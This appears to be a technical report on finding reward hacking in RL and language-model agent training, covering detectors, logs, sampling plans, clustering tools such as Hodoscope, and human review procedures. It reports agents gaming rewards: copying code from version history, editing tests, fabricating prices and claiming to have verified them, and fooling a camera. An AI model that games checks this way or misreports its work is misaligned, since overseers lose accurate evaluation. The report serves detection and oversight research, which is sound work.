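| Riverraid | Penalised shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Used medical risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The clearest case involves cars joining a highway from a ramp. The designer wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size kept their cars stopped on the ramp. The average speed rose because the cars on the highway, which were far more numerous, no longer had to make room. But the average commute became much longer because some people were stuck on the ramp.

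Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes *phase transitions*. They make it hard to predict how a slightly larger network will behave from the trend among smaller ones, so reviewers who have checked a reward with a small agent need to check it again with the full-sized one.

Longer training and more precise control also made agents better at exploiting a reward. In Riverraid, larger networks did no worse under the reward that neglected smooth movement, but with longer training the task metric first rose along with the return and then fell. In the traffic task, Pan and colleagues let the agent choose its acceleration more precisely. The task metric fell while the return stayed roughly constant, so monitoring the return alone would not have revealed the decline.

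A positive correlation between the written and true rewards is only weak evidence that an agent is not reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation on 30 trajectories from each of two checkpoints, one from very early in training and one with the highest return. The correlation was lower at the highest-return checkpoint but usually still strongly positive, even where hacking occurred. It was negative only for the reward that replaced commute time with speed.

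Whether these count as failures depends on accepting Pan and colleagues' choice of true reward. A log can show that two measures diverge, but a person has to decide which one to trust. Few people would object to the choice for the merging cars. The insulin example is more debatable, because the written reward was for lowering medical risk, and larger networks did lower it. They count as worse because they used more insulin, and the task metric was the expected cost to a patient with little money. At the prices Pan and colleagues use, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. Many doctors would probably still choose the larger network's treatment.

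### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Often nobody can measure the true reward during training, so Pan and colleagues set a detection task that doesn't require it. The detector is given a *trusted policy*, which people have checked and found acceptable though not ideal, and must determine whether another policy is problematic.

Their detectors run the unknown policy and pause at regular intervals. At each pause they compare the probabilities that the two policies give to each possible action in that situation. One measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance, which for a list of possible actions a is

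$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left(\sqrt{P(a)} - \sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2$$

If the trusted policy would keep the current COVID rules with probability 0.9 and tighten them with probability 0.1, and these probabilities are reversed for the unknown policy, the distance between the two policies is 0.4. The distance is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that would never choose the same action. The detector scores a whole run by either the mean or the range of its distances. Another version measures the difference between the policies with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead.

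The results below are AUROC values, which give the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would get 50%.

| Faulty reward | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured in one place | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
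| Merging traffic, speed instead of commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The two that use a mean did little better than chance on the task where cars stopped on the ramp, perhaps because a long run of ordinary driving dilutes a difference that matters only at the merge. The samples are also tiny. With seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, a score of 81.0% means that the detector ranked 17 of 21 pairs correctly. One of the researchers had labelled the policies by their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice.

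Pan and colleagues also report F-1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are right with the share of problematic policies found. These scores look better than they are, because a detector can score well by flagging every policy. On the first task, where seven of the ten policies were problematic, flagging all ten would score 2 × 7 / (10 + 7), or 0.824, which is what all three detectors scored. Five of the 15 published F-1 scores are no higher than flagging every policy would achieve.

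A more basic problem with comparing actions is that a policy's distance from the trusted one doesn't show whether it is worse. If the trusted parcel robot delivers 12 parcels, one that has found a quicker route and delivers 20 will also look anomalous. The definition in *Correlated Proxies* later avoided this false alarm by comparing the two policies' true rewards instead of their actions, but that again requires knowing the true reward.

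### Logs of language-model training

Language-model agents have since given reviewers more to log, because software can count almost anything in a transcript. Verma recommends saving a record of every trajectory with its total reward, the value of each reward component, whether the answer was correct, the tool calls, and flags for malformed or cut-off output. The record should also name the version of the reward code, so that someone can rescore old trajectories after the code changes. If that takes too much space, Verma keeps every evaluation trajectory and a sample of the training trajectories. In his runs, the training software passed the reward function only the finished text and the reference answer, so the logger had to recover the tool calls from the text.

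One of those runs trained an agent to answer questions by searching. Its reward was a score for overlap with the correct answer, plus a bonus for *grounding* (using words from the retrieved passages), minus penalties for extra tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls. The agent could earn the bonus and avoid the penalties whether or not its answer was correct. On held-out questions, an average of about 26.8% of answers exactly matched the reference around step 500. By step 1,000 that share had dropped to 19.9%, while the training score had climbed to about 0.50 and grounding was at about 88%.

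Verma's text dates the split to step 1,302, when the run collapsed, but his table shows it by step 1,000. He thought cut-off answers were to blame and doubled the limit on output length, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416. He also writes that the agent learned to search a lot, whereas his table shows about one query per question at step 1,000. If the table is right, the agent was avoiding the penalties by searching very little. It is worth keeping a component log because reviewers can use it to settle questions like this.

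The task metric, the other half of the comparison, can also be unreliable. Verma reports that two evaluations of a later version of the agent, both with 500 samples per dataset, gave 30.8% and 23.1%. That gap is larger than the fall that revealed the hacking. He hasn't established the cause, but suspects differences in the questions, the tool description or the code that extracts answers. A divergence between the two curves is therefore informative only if the evaluation stays the same from one checkpoint to the next and has enough questions. With 36 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points either way.

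Verma says that most failed runs show signs of trouble 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve breaks. Several of the signs he watches, such as a loss of variety in the agent's output, indicate stalled learning. A sudden jump in the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as, is more often a sign of reward hacking. He suggests a limit of about 0.5 as a starting point. His thresholds come from his own small-scale runs. A controlled study has also examined when hacking begins in rubric-based training.

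Larger developers have built systems to analyse trajectories in bulk. *SearchArt* (2026), a report from Huawei Cloud on a search agent with 27 billion parameters, describes plotting the number and share of valid tool calls (those that run and return something meaningful) for different kinds of trajectory. Many trajectories had filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, without producing an answer. The agent was *over-searching*, repeating searches that found little, and the plots helped to rule out the outside services as the cause. The team added a penalty for redundant calls instead of excluding all the overlong trajectories from training, since some were useful.

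*AgentOmnia* (2026), from the same company, compares trajectories that earned high rewards with those that earned little or nothing. In some tasks up to 10% of tool calls were faulty, for example because they named a tool that didn't exist, and over 70% of the faulty calls were in failed trajectories. That share would be no more than expected if failed trajectories also contained 70% of all calls. In failed trajectories, the agent also tended to repeat calls until the context ran out, when it should have asked the user for missing information.

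Comparisons like these are good for finding why an agent fails to earn reward, but much less useful when the reward itself is wrong, because they use that reward to classify trajectories as successes or failures. Applied to the parcel robots, the method would class the re-droppers as successes and the honest robots as failures, and the results would suggest that the honest ones should drop more often. A reviewer can avoid this by sorting trajectories by the task metric, or by examining the ones that earned the most reward. *AgentOmnia* describes a separate audit of suspicious high-reward trajectories, in which a language model tries to distinguish real hacking from a mistaken judge, a broken environment or a lax rubric.

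*SearchArt* also has an automated auditor, which works from a written set of criteria and known hacks. The team adds its findings to this set after each experiment. It keeps the updated auditor only if the auditor catches at least 95% of the hacks in a test set and wrongly flags fewer than 5% of normal trajectories, among other conditions. Even an auditor at those limits would raise mostly false alarms if hacking were rare. Among 10,000 trajectories with 100 hacks, it would catch 95 and wrongly flag 495. The test set also includes only hacks that someone has already found or invented.

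### What the numbers miss

Some of the high-reward trajectories in *AgentOmnia* contained faults that no ordinary statistic would reveal. In one shopping task, the agent made up prices for groceries that weren't listed and claimed to have verified the total. This need not affect the number of tool calls, the length of the run or the rate of malformed output. A developer could now write a check that compares every quoted price with what the tools returned, but had no reason to write one until someone noticed the fault.

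A task metric can also share the reward's flaw, like a warehouse metric that counts drops, and then the two curves rise together. This could have happened less obviously in Pan and colleagues' work on Riverraid, where one reward was for surviving as long as possible without shooting. Some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game carried on. The task metric was the game score, and a frozen plane can't earn points by passing checkpoints. If the metric had been survival time, it would have rated the frozen plane highly. Developers of language-model agents take a similar risk when they use the same model judge, or the same code for extracting answers, for both the reward and the evaluation score.

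Even a sound metric may not show how the agent got its result. Verma describes two agents with the same share of correct answers. One searched and used what it found, while the other ignored the search tool and answered from memory. He expects only the agent that searched to cope with facts it hasn't memorised.

Averages can also hide a fault that the log has recorded. Suppose 99 out of 100 parcel robots deliver 20 parcels each, and the last delivers one parcel and re-drops it 114 times. The average return is 149.5 instead of 140, and the average number of parcels delivered is 19.81 instead of 20. Dividing total drops by total parcels gives 1.06, which is easy to mistake for noise. Calculating the ratio for each robot first gives an average of 2.14, which might prompt a closer look, and a maximum of 115.

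## Choosing which behaviour to review

Whatever the training statistics show, someone still has to look at some of the behaviour. The simplest way to choose it is at random. If a share p of all trajectories contain a fault, the chance that n random ones all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

For a fault in 1% of trajectories, 50 random clips miss it 61% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty clip, a reviewer needs

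$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

which comes to 299. For small p, the answer is always close to 3/p.

| Share of trajectories with the fault | Chance that 50 random clips miss it | Clips needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 8% | 59 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises the fault on sight. Someone who notices it only half the time needs 598 clips instead of 299. By the same formula, a reviewer who has watched 50 clips without a fault can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 5.8% of trajectories have one.

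Faults can be much rarer than 1%. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) describes Occamy-1.0, a language-model agent for office work, and an audit of 4,352 trajectories. The team first used fixed rules to screen for signs of tampering. It then reviewed every trajectory in the context of its task, reviewed anything suspicious a second time, and checked the serious cases against the raw tool calls. It confirmed a case only if it could link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation.

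Four cases passed this test, about 0.09% of the batch. At that rate, a reviewer sampling new trajectories would need to read about 3,260 for a 95% chance of seeing one case. Sampling from the same batch without repeats, the reviewer would need about 2,290, more than half the batch. The true rate may be higher, since the team left cases with missing evidence unconfirmed.

### Sampling by task

All four confirmed cases came from repeated attempts at the same task, which affects how a reviewer should distribute their reading across tasks. Suppose the batch contained 272 tasks with 16 attempts at each, and the reviewer had time to read 272 trajectories.

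| How the reviewer picks 272 trajectories | Chance of seeing a hack if 4 of the 16 attempts hack | Chance if all 16 hack |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt at 17 random tasks | 6% | 6% |
| At random from the whole batch | 23% | 64% |
| One random attempt at each task | 25% | 100% |

Reading many attempts at a few tasks is clearly the worst choice. Reading one attempt per task is much better than random sampling if the task makes the hack so likely that most attempts go wrong, but barely better if only a quarter of them do. Once a reviewer has found one case, though, the other attempts at that task are the obvious place to look for more.

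The reviewer can also look for tasks that should be impossible but sometimes earn reward. Some of Occamy's practice tasks asked for things the agent couldn't do, such as interpreting images through an outside service without a working key, but the agent could still earn reward by making up a plausible answer. The Accio Team also says an agent can sometimes pass a task that requires a broken tool by reading the service's database directly. Developers often choose training tasks by pass rate, and an impossible task that the agent occasionally passes looks the same as a hard but useful one. The rare passes are therefore worth reading before anyone trains on them.

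The team concludes that reward hacking at this scale comes mainly from defective tasks, with little sign of strategic deception by the model. That may be right, but the evidence is weak because the audit produced only four confirmed cases, all from one task.

### High returns and sudden changes

The trajectories with the highest returns are an obvious place to look for reward hacking. Of the 100 parcel robots in the previous section, the one that re-drops its parcel has by far the highest return. A reviewer who watches the clips in descending order of return will see it first, whereas one who watches them in random order would need about 50 clips on average to find it.

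Sorting by reward works less well when many trajectories tie for first place, as they do when a coding agent gets 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. The reviewer then needs another way to rank the successes. One of the signals in the Occamy audit was unusually high reward for little work, which would pick out an agent that copied a solution in two steps, but also one that was good at the task.

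Clips chosen because they look suspicious can't show how common a fault is. If the ten highest returns all come from re-dropping, the share of faulty robots could be 10% or 100%. Keeping some of the viewing time for a random sample is sensible because the sample can be used to estimate this share and may also reveal faults that earn only an average return.

Reviewers can also compare an early checkpoint with a late one, preferably from the same starting positions. A robot that keeps lifting and lowering a parcel might seem to be straightening it, but the behaviour looks odder beside a clip of the same robot, earlier in training, leaving the parcel and fetching the next one. A jump in return is the natural place to make this comparison, although behaviour can also change while the return stays flat. In one of the Accio Team's runs, the agent's use of simultaneous tool calls varied a lot during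 a long plateau in reward, and the reward began to rise only after the variation settled down. The team treats such drift as a reason to look, and doesn't intervene automatically. (A later section covers software that searches for the point where hacking began.) Comparing checkpoints won't reveal a fault that was there from the start.

### Environments that test the reward

Sometimes every trajectory looks fine because the agent was never in a situation where it could go wrong. Suppose a conveyor in the dispatch bay takes each parcel away as soon as it lands. The robot can't drop the same parcel twice, so a reward for every drop and a reward for every distinct parcel produce the same behaviour. A reviewer could watch a thousand clips from this warehouse without learning which reward the designer had written, because the fault appears only where dropped parcels stay within the robot's reach.

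He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, automated the search for environments like that. Their method builds on *Inverse Reward Design*, treating the designer's reward weights as evidence about the true ones. If the designer chose weights $\tilde{w}$ after looking at a set of environments $\mathcal{M}$, the method assumes

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \mathcal{M}) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}} R_{w^*}(\xi_{\tilde{w},M})\Big)$$

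Here $w^*$ is the true weights, $\xi_{\tilde{w},M}$ is the best trajectory in environment M according to the designer's weights, and β measures how reliable the designer is. Under this model, designers tend to pick weights that lead to good behaviour in the environments they have looked at. Many different true rewards usually remain plausible even once the designer's weights are known.

The method then proposes the environment that should narrow the possibilities most:

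$$f(M) = H[w] - \mathbb{E}\big[H[w \mid \text{the designer's answer for } M]\big]$$

H is the entropy, which measures the remaining uncertainty about the weights. The designer sees how the agent behaves in the proposed environment and revises the weights accordingly, and then the cycle repeats.

He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane among traffic cones and other cars. They compared their method with choosing environments at random and with choosing the most crowded ones. With simulated designers, the reward improved faster under their method. They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own university to revise a reward over four rounds with each method. They counted how often cars using the revised rewards broke any of seven rules in new environments, for example by colliding or leaving the road. Their method led to the fewest violations on average.

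Crowded roads were a poor choice because they tended to be repetitive and earlier revisions had already dealt with their difficulties. In one of the proposed environments, the agent crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars. In several of the environments that experts rated most highly as edge cases, the car broke none of the seven rules but narrowly missed another vehicle. An automatic search for rule violations would have missed these cases, so human review was still needed.

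The method needs a lot of computation because it has to work out the best trajectory for every plausible reward in every candidate environment. With 1,000 rewards and 100 environments, each proposal requires solving 100,000 planning problems. This is feasible for a simple simulated car, but He and Dragan say it is intractable when each problem requires a full reinforcement learning run. The method also can't propose an environment that isn't in the designer's collection.

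### Behaviour the agent hasn't tried yet

Software can generate the behaviour to be reviewed as well as choose the environment. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) applies this to learned reward models. The software first learns from random behaviour how the environment responds to actions. It then generates short trajectories that no agent has carried out, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The labels go back into training the reward model.

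| Kind of trajectory | Reason for showing it |
|---|---|
| Highest predicted reward | The reward model may be wrong about what is good |
| Lowest predicted reward | Real trajectories may contain few dangerous moments |
| Most disagreement among several versions of the reward model | A label will settle an uncertain case |
| Least similar to earlier examples | The labels may have missed whole areas of behaviour |

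In one experiment, an agent on a square map had to reach a goal region without entering a trap. The example trajectories moved up and to the right into the goal, and the reward model extrapolated from them, predicting high reward for going further in the same direction. The trajectories with the highest predicted reward therefore headed for the top right corner, far past the goal. Labelling these steps neutral removed the error before any agent could exploit it.

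The finished reward model identified every unsafe state in the test data, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents whose reward models had learned only from real trajectories failed in 75% of runs. But Reddy and colleagues had designed the test to favour invented trajectories. Agents started training in one corner and testing in the opposite one, near a trap they had rarely come across. When training and testing started in the same place, invented trajectories did no better than real ones, and sometimes worse.

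It's also unclear how much the trajectories with the highest predicted reward contributed. When Reddy and colleagues removed each kind of trajectory from the map experiment, only removing the uncertain ones hurt performance. In a car racing game, the trajectories with the lowest predicted reward mattered most, because they showed the car leaving the road.

All the labels came from a program that knew the true reward, but a person may find an invented clip hard to judge, especially if it shows something physically impossible. The software can be adjusted to balance usefulness against realism, and the most realistic setting worked best in the racing game. The approach depends on a good model of the environment, which can be hard to learn when the agent's observations are images.

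### Grouping similar behaviour

Many clips show nearly the same thing, so a reviewer can save time by judging them in groups. *Interactive Reward Tuning*, by Shi, Zhu and colleagues, presents a display that draws each trajectory as a point on a two-dimensional map, with similar trajectories close together. The reviewer selects a cluster and sees a few sample videos, the reward weights that produced them, and charts of how each measurement changed over time. If the lines on the charts lie close together, the sample videos probably represent the whole cluster.

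Their example is a simulated walking robot that should do the splits. Its reward is the sum of four components, for the angle between the thighs, closeness to the ground, straight legs and a straight torso. The map has two main clusters. In the larger one, the robot keeps its body straight and falls over, because the weights put most of the reward on straightness. The reviewer can dismiss this whole cluster after a short look. The other cluster contains real attempts at the splits, but in some the robot tips over at the end and in others it bends its legs. After seeing these mistakes once, the reviewer can filter out every trajectory that ends with the torso near the ground or the legs bent, without watching them all.

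Shi and colleagues tested the idea with simulated users who had to find a hidden target among 200 random points. Users who chose a cluster, and then chose between smaller clusters within it, needed about 15 queries and reached an average score of 0.954, where 1 would be the target itself. Users who compared points in pairs reached 0.929. With a different model of how users make mistakes, the gap was wider, at 0.972 for clusters and 0.904 for pairs.

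These numbers show that the search procedure is efficient on an idealised map, but not that people find more faults with it. The simulation assumes that nearby points deserve similar scores, whereas a rare hack may sit inside a cluster of good behaviour because it differs in only one detail. The display also needs a policy already trained on many combinations of weights.

### Comparing groups of agents

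Grouping is harder for language-model agents, because two agents can do the same thing in different projects and leave very different text behind. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) describe *Hodoscope*, a tool that deals with this problem and then compares groups of agents. They assume that a hack is rarely equally common across groups. A strong model may use it when a weak one doesn't, or the same model may use it on only one set of tasks.

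Hodoscope works on single actions, each consisting of one tool call and its result. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason. The model is instructed to leave out project names and file paths, so reading part of a file gets almost the same summary in any project. Another model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, called an *embedding*, in which similar summaries have similar numbers. The tool then reduces each list to a point on a two-dimensional map.

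For each group g, Hodoscope estimates how densely the group's actions fill each part of the map. With K groups, the density difference at a point p is

$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat{f}_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} \hat{f}_{g'}(p)$$

where $\hat{f}_g$ is the estimated density for group g. If one model has a density of 0.9 at some point and two others have 0.1 and 0.3, the difference for the first model is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The map shows positive values in red and negative ones in blue. A reviewer looks for red areas, clicks on a few points there and reads the original tool calls.

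Reviewers who prefer a list can have the tool rank the actions. The top place goes to the action with the largest density difference, and each later place to the action i with the highest

$$\text{score}(i) = w(\Delta_g(x_i)) \cdot \min_{j \in S} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

where $x_i$ is the action's position on the map, S is the set of actions already on the list and w converts the density difference into a weight between 0 and 1. Multiplying by the distance to the nearest listed action keeps the list from filling up with near copies.

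### The Commit0 discovery

Zhong and colleagues used the tool on Commit0, a benchmark that removes most of the code from a software library and asks an agent to rewrite it. When they compared the available models, MiniMax-M2.5 stood out for a cluster of actions that read the project's version history. The benchmark's developers had left the original code in that history, and the agent was copying it.

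After the maintainers removed the old history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Its average running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, so it had been fast because it was skipping the work. Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the published scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests the benchmark has 16 tasks. If so, each of these smaller falls is two tasks and could partly be chance, while MiniMax-M2.5's fall from eight tasks to three is harder to explain that way.

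The tool also found two problems that were already known. In one, the coding model iQuest-Coder-V1 used version history on SWE-bench. The other involved GPT-5 on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, for instance by editing the tests. Zhong and colleagues report that finding each one took less than 10 minutes and at most 12 actions.

They then measured how far down the ranked list the first confirmed case appeared, averaged over ten repetitions:

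| Test | Actions in the group | Share that were confirmed cases | First case with Hodoscope | First case at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0, MiniMax-M2.5 | 940 | 17.3% | 1st | 6th |
| ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 | 26,375 | 1.1% | 4th | 91st |
| SWE-bench, iQuest-Coder-V1 | 4,006 | 3.3% | 3rd | 29th |

Finding a fault of frequency p by random sampling takes about 1/p samples on average, which matches the random results. Hodoscope reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 6 to 23, with the largest reduction where the fault was rarest.

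Comparing groups made a large difference on only one of the three tests. When Zhong and colleagues ranked actions only by how common they were within their own group, the first case came 1st on Commit0 and 4th on SWE-bench, about as early as before, but fell to 62nd on ImpossibleBench. Spreading the picks across the map without using density was worse than random on all three tests. Removing the summaries did the most harm on SWE-bench, where the first case fell from 3rd to 31st. Cheaper, older models summarised and embedded the actions about as well as the default ones, which had cost around 35 dollars for 11,855 actions.

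### A judge that needed to be told

Since a language model already reads every action to summarise it, a developer might also ask it to flag the bad ones. Zhong and colleagues tried this with one of the SWE-bench actions in which the agent searched the version history for the fix. They showed it to Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a model judge, and asked whether anything looked suspicious. The judge called it "a routine investigation step", but flagged it when they added a description of the exploit.

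This was one action and one judge, so it doesn't show how often judges miss such things. A person who saw only this call might well have agreed with the judge, because programmers routinely consult version histories. The cluster on the map gives a reviewer a reason to read on and see what the agent did with the information.

Reviewers can also add what they find this way to a judge's instructions, though the benefit depends on the judge. Zhong and colleagues picked six examples of cheating from the ImpossibleBench map and added them to a prompt that already told the judge to look for cheating. GPT-4o-mini's AUROC for telling hacked trajectories from honest ones rose from 61.9% to 68.4%. The AUROC of GPT-5.4-mini, a much stronger judge, fell from 96.7% to 92.6%. With the threshold set to flag 5% of honest trajectories, GPT-5.4-mini caught 58% of hacks, down from 86%. The examples may have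 led it to focus on those hacks and overlook others.

### What a comparison can miss

The ranking tests used fixed rules to identify confirmed cases, and no fresh reviewers took part. On SWE-bench, for example, any action that listed or displayed the version history counted. Zhong and colleagues point out that such rules miss subtler hacks, so a reviewer might find a real case earlier than the tests suggest. But a reviewer may also reach the right action and see nothing wrong with it. On ImpossibleBench and SWE-bench, only about one of the first 20 actions on the list was a confirmed case, and a reviewer would have had to pick it out from the rest. The people who recognised these hacks in the case studies were the tool's own developers.

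Comparing groups doesn't expose a fault that is equally common in all of them. If five parcel robots train on the same faulty reward and all learn to re-drop, comparing them won't reveal the fault. The reviewer would need a group in which the fault is absent or less common, such as an earlier checkpoint or robots trained on a different reward. On Commit0, several models copied from the history, but the cluster was still visible because MiniMax-M2.5 copied much more than the others.

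Very rare faults are also a problem, because a handful of actions may not form a visible cluster. The four hacks in the Occamy audit could easily be missed on a map of several thousand trajectories, each containing many actions. Most visible clusters will reflect harmless differences, such as one model's preference for a different way of debugging, but the reviewer has to read the actions to know which are harmless.

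## Watching videos and reading transcripts

Once reviewers have chosen a behaviour to review, they have to judge whether it is what the designer wanted. If it isn't, they have to work out whether the reward is wrong or the agent has learned badly. Different groups have described parts of a procedure for this, and the parts fit together in a fairly natural order.

### The review, step by step

The reviewer should write down the expected behaviour before watching anything. For the parcel robot, the reviewer might write that it carries a parcel to the dispatch bay, leaves it there and fetches another, about once every 30 seconds. Without this note, a reviewer who sees the robot lifting and lowering the same parcel can easily think up a good reason for it. The note can be much less precise than a reward function. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind review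 of such faults, points out that it is often easier to tell whether an agent has achieved an outcome than to specify the outcome exactly.

The next step is to check that the video shows the outcome. During the work for *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a model judge scored clips in which the camera angle hid the result. The researchers noticed this only when they watched the clips themselves, and then rendered them again. An agent can also learn to exploit a camera angle. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. A second camera at the side would have shown the gap. For the parcel robot, one camera could follow the robot and another could film the bay from above, so that the reviewer would see that the pile of parcels wasn't growing.

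Some faults do not show up on video from any camera angle. One policy in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* controlled a robot arm that scratches a patient's itch, and it scored well on the reward supplied with the task. At one point the robot pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. To notice this, a reviewer needs a plot of the contact force, so someone has to think of recording that force.

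After watching, the reviewer gives two separate ratings, one for whether the agent did the task and one for whether it did it in the expected way. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* calls these completion and naturalness. Its two raters scored each on a five-point scale and said how confident they were. They saw the clips in random order with the task description, but didn't know which method had produced each clip. They rated 75 clips high for completion, and 11 of those low for naturalness. A reviewer who asked only whether the agent had done the task would have approved all 75. (How closely such ratings follow the task metric varies a lot between tasks, which the next section takes up.)

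*RDA* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to write and revise rewards. The paper makes a similar distinction between success and alignment with the instruction. On a set of simulated humanoid tasks, the system's policies succeeded about as often as Eureka's but followed the instruction more often. In the warehouse example, the robot that delivers 15 parcels and then keeps re-dropping the last one might get 4 out of 5 for completion and 1 for naturalness.

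The reviewer should see the reward only after rating the run, because a high score could influence the ratings. The display should show each reward component over time, next to the video. In the interface that Shi and colleagues built, a reviewer can select part of a single run's chart. The software then picks out key frames from that part, and the reviewer can see bars for the robot's action and the rewards at any of those frames. If a robot delivers parcels as intended, the drop component would jump by 10 every 30 seconds. If the robot keeps re-dropping one parcel, the component would jump at 30 seconds, 35, 40 and so on, and the frame at every jump would show the same parcel.

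The reviewer can now name the component that rewarded the odd behaviour and say why. Here the reviewer might guess that the drop component gives reward whenever a parcel touches the floor of the bay, even if it has already given reward for that parcel. This guess is more useful to the designer than a note that the robot "behaves strangely", because someone can test it.

The easiest test is to change the suspected part of the reward and rescore the saved run. Giving the reward only once per parcel lowers the return for re-dropping from 1,090 to −50. The reviewer can also change the environment, for example by switching on a conveyor that takes delivered parcels away, and see whether the jumps in reward stop. This result is harder to interpret because the policy wasn't trained with the conveyor and might fail just because it is new. Retraining on the revised reward is the most convincing test,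 but it takes the most compute.

Reviewers can also write a short program that carries out the odd behaviour on purpose, to see how much reward it earns. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* does this for tasks in which a humanoid should walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 trained policies filmed for the paper earned at least 75% of the reward level that counts as success, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two scripted policies, one hopping while facing backwards and the other rocking in place, earned about as much. Those two involved no training, so the reward function itself, rather than a quirk of the training method, must be rewarding the wrong movements.

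### Is the reward or the learning at fault?

Strange behaviour doesn't always mean that the reward is wrong. To find out, the reviewer can record a demonstration of the intended behaviour and score it with the same reward function. The demonstration can come from a person with a joystick, a script or an older policy. If people agree that the odd behaviour is worse than the demonstration, the comparison has two main outcomes:

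$$G(\tau_{\text{odd}}) > G(\tau_{\text{demo}}) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the reward is at fault}$$

$$G(\tau_{\text{odd}}) < G(\tau_{\text{demo}}) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{suspect the learning}$$

In the first case, better training would only make the agent behave badly more reliably. In the second, the reward function already scores the right behaviour higher, but the agent hasn't found it or can't reproduce it. This is the ordering test from the start of the report, applied to one trajectory from the agent and one from the demonstrator. The loophole check by Knox and colleagues is similar, but it uses a minimally corrected version of the agent's own trajectory instead of a demonstration.

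| What the parcel robot does | Its return | Return of the demonstration | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers one parcel and keeps re-dropping it | 1,090 | 140 | Reward |
| Delivers 15, then re-drops the last | 390 | 140 | Reward |
| Bumps into shelves and delivers three | −30 | 140 | Too little training |
| Takes parcels to where the bay used to be | −60 | 140 | Poor generalisation |

The last robot was trained in a warehouse where the bay was always by the north wall. When the designer moves the bay, the robot still leaves its parcels by the north wall and earns nothing for them. A person delivering to the new bay would earn 140, so the reward correctly ranks delivering to the bay above leaving parcels by the wall. The robot learned to leave parcels by the north wall, which worked in training only because the bay was there.

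Further checks can separate the possible learning faults. If the return is still rising, the agent probably needs more training. If the agent does well in familiar warehouses but badly in new ones, the problem is generalisation. A bug may show up as a difference between the logged return and the return the reviewer recalculates from the saved trajectory. These faults can occur together.

Engineers use the same reasoning outside reinforcement learning. Ng's book *Machine Learning Yearning* calls it the Optimization Verification test. For example, suppose a translation program searches for the sentence with the highest score. If a good human translation scores higher than the program's poor output, the search is at fault; otherwise, the scoring is. Ng's lecture slides describe a helicopter controller that learned in a simulator to minimise the squared distance from the desired position, but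 flies much worse than a human pilot. Here the simulator could also be at fault, and it is the natural place to start if the controller flies well in simulation and badly outside. If the pilot flies better but has a higher cost, the cost function is missing something, perhaps a penalty for violent corrections.

The test depends on the reviewer's judgement that the odd behaviour is worse. Suppose a parcel robot drives everywhere in reverse, delivers 22 parcels and gets a return of 160, against the demonstrator's 140. It looks very odd, but it has found a better way to do the job. Both runs also have to start from the same position and end under the same rules. If the environment is random, the reviewer should compare averages over several runs.

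A favourable result shows only that the reward correctly ranks the two behaviours the reviewer compared. One version of the reward-writing system in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* checked, before training, that each candidate reward scored a scripted expert above a policy that moved at random. The check rejected none of roughly 600 candidates, and the researchers later removed it. It was too easy to pass, as was the check that the parcel reward ranks working above standing still. Reviewers should instead compare the demonstration with the most suspicious thing a trained agent has done.

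### The boat and the block-stacking arm

The best-known fault of this kind comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the company included the game in an internal benchmark and used the game's score as the reward. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but doesn't directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI had assumed that a boat with a high score would have raced well.

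The agent found a lagoon away from the main route and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players. Someone who looked only at the score would have concluded that the agent was better than people at the game, but anyone watching the video would easily see that it was circling in flames and never finishing the race.

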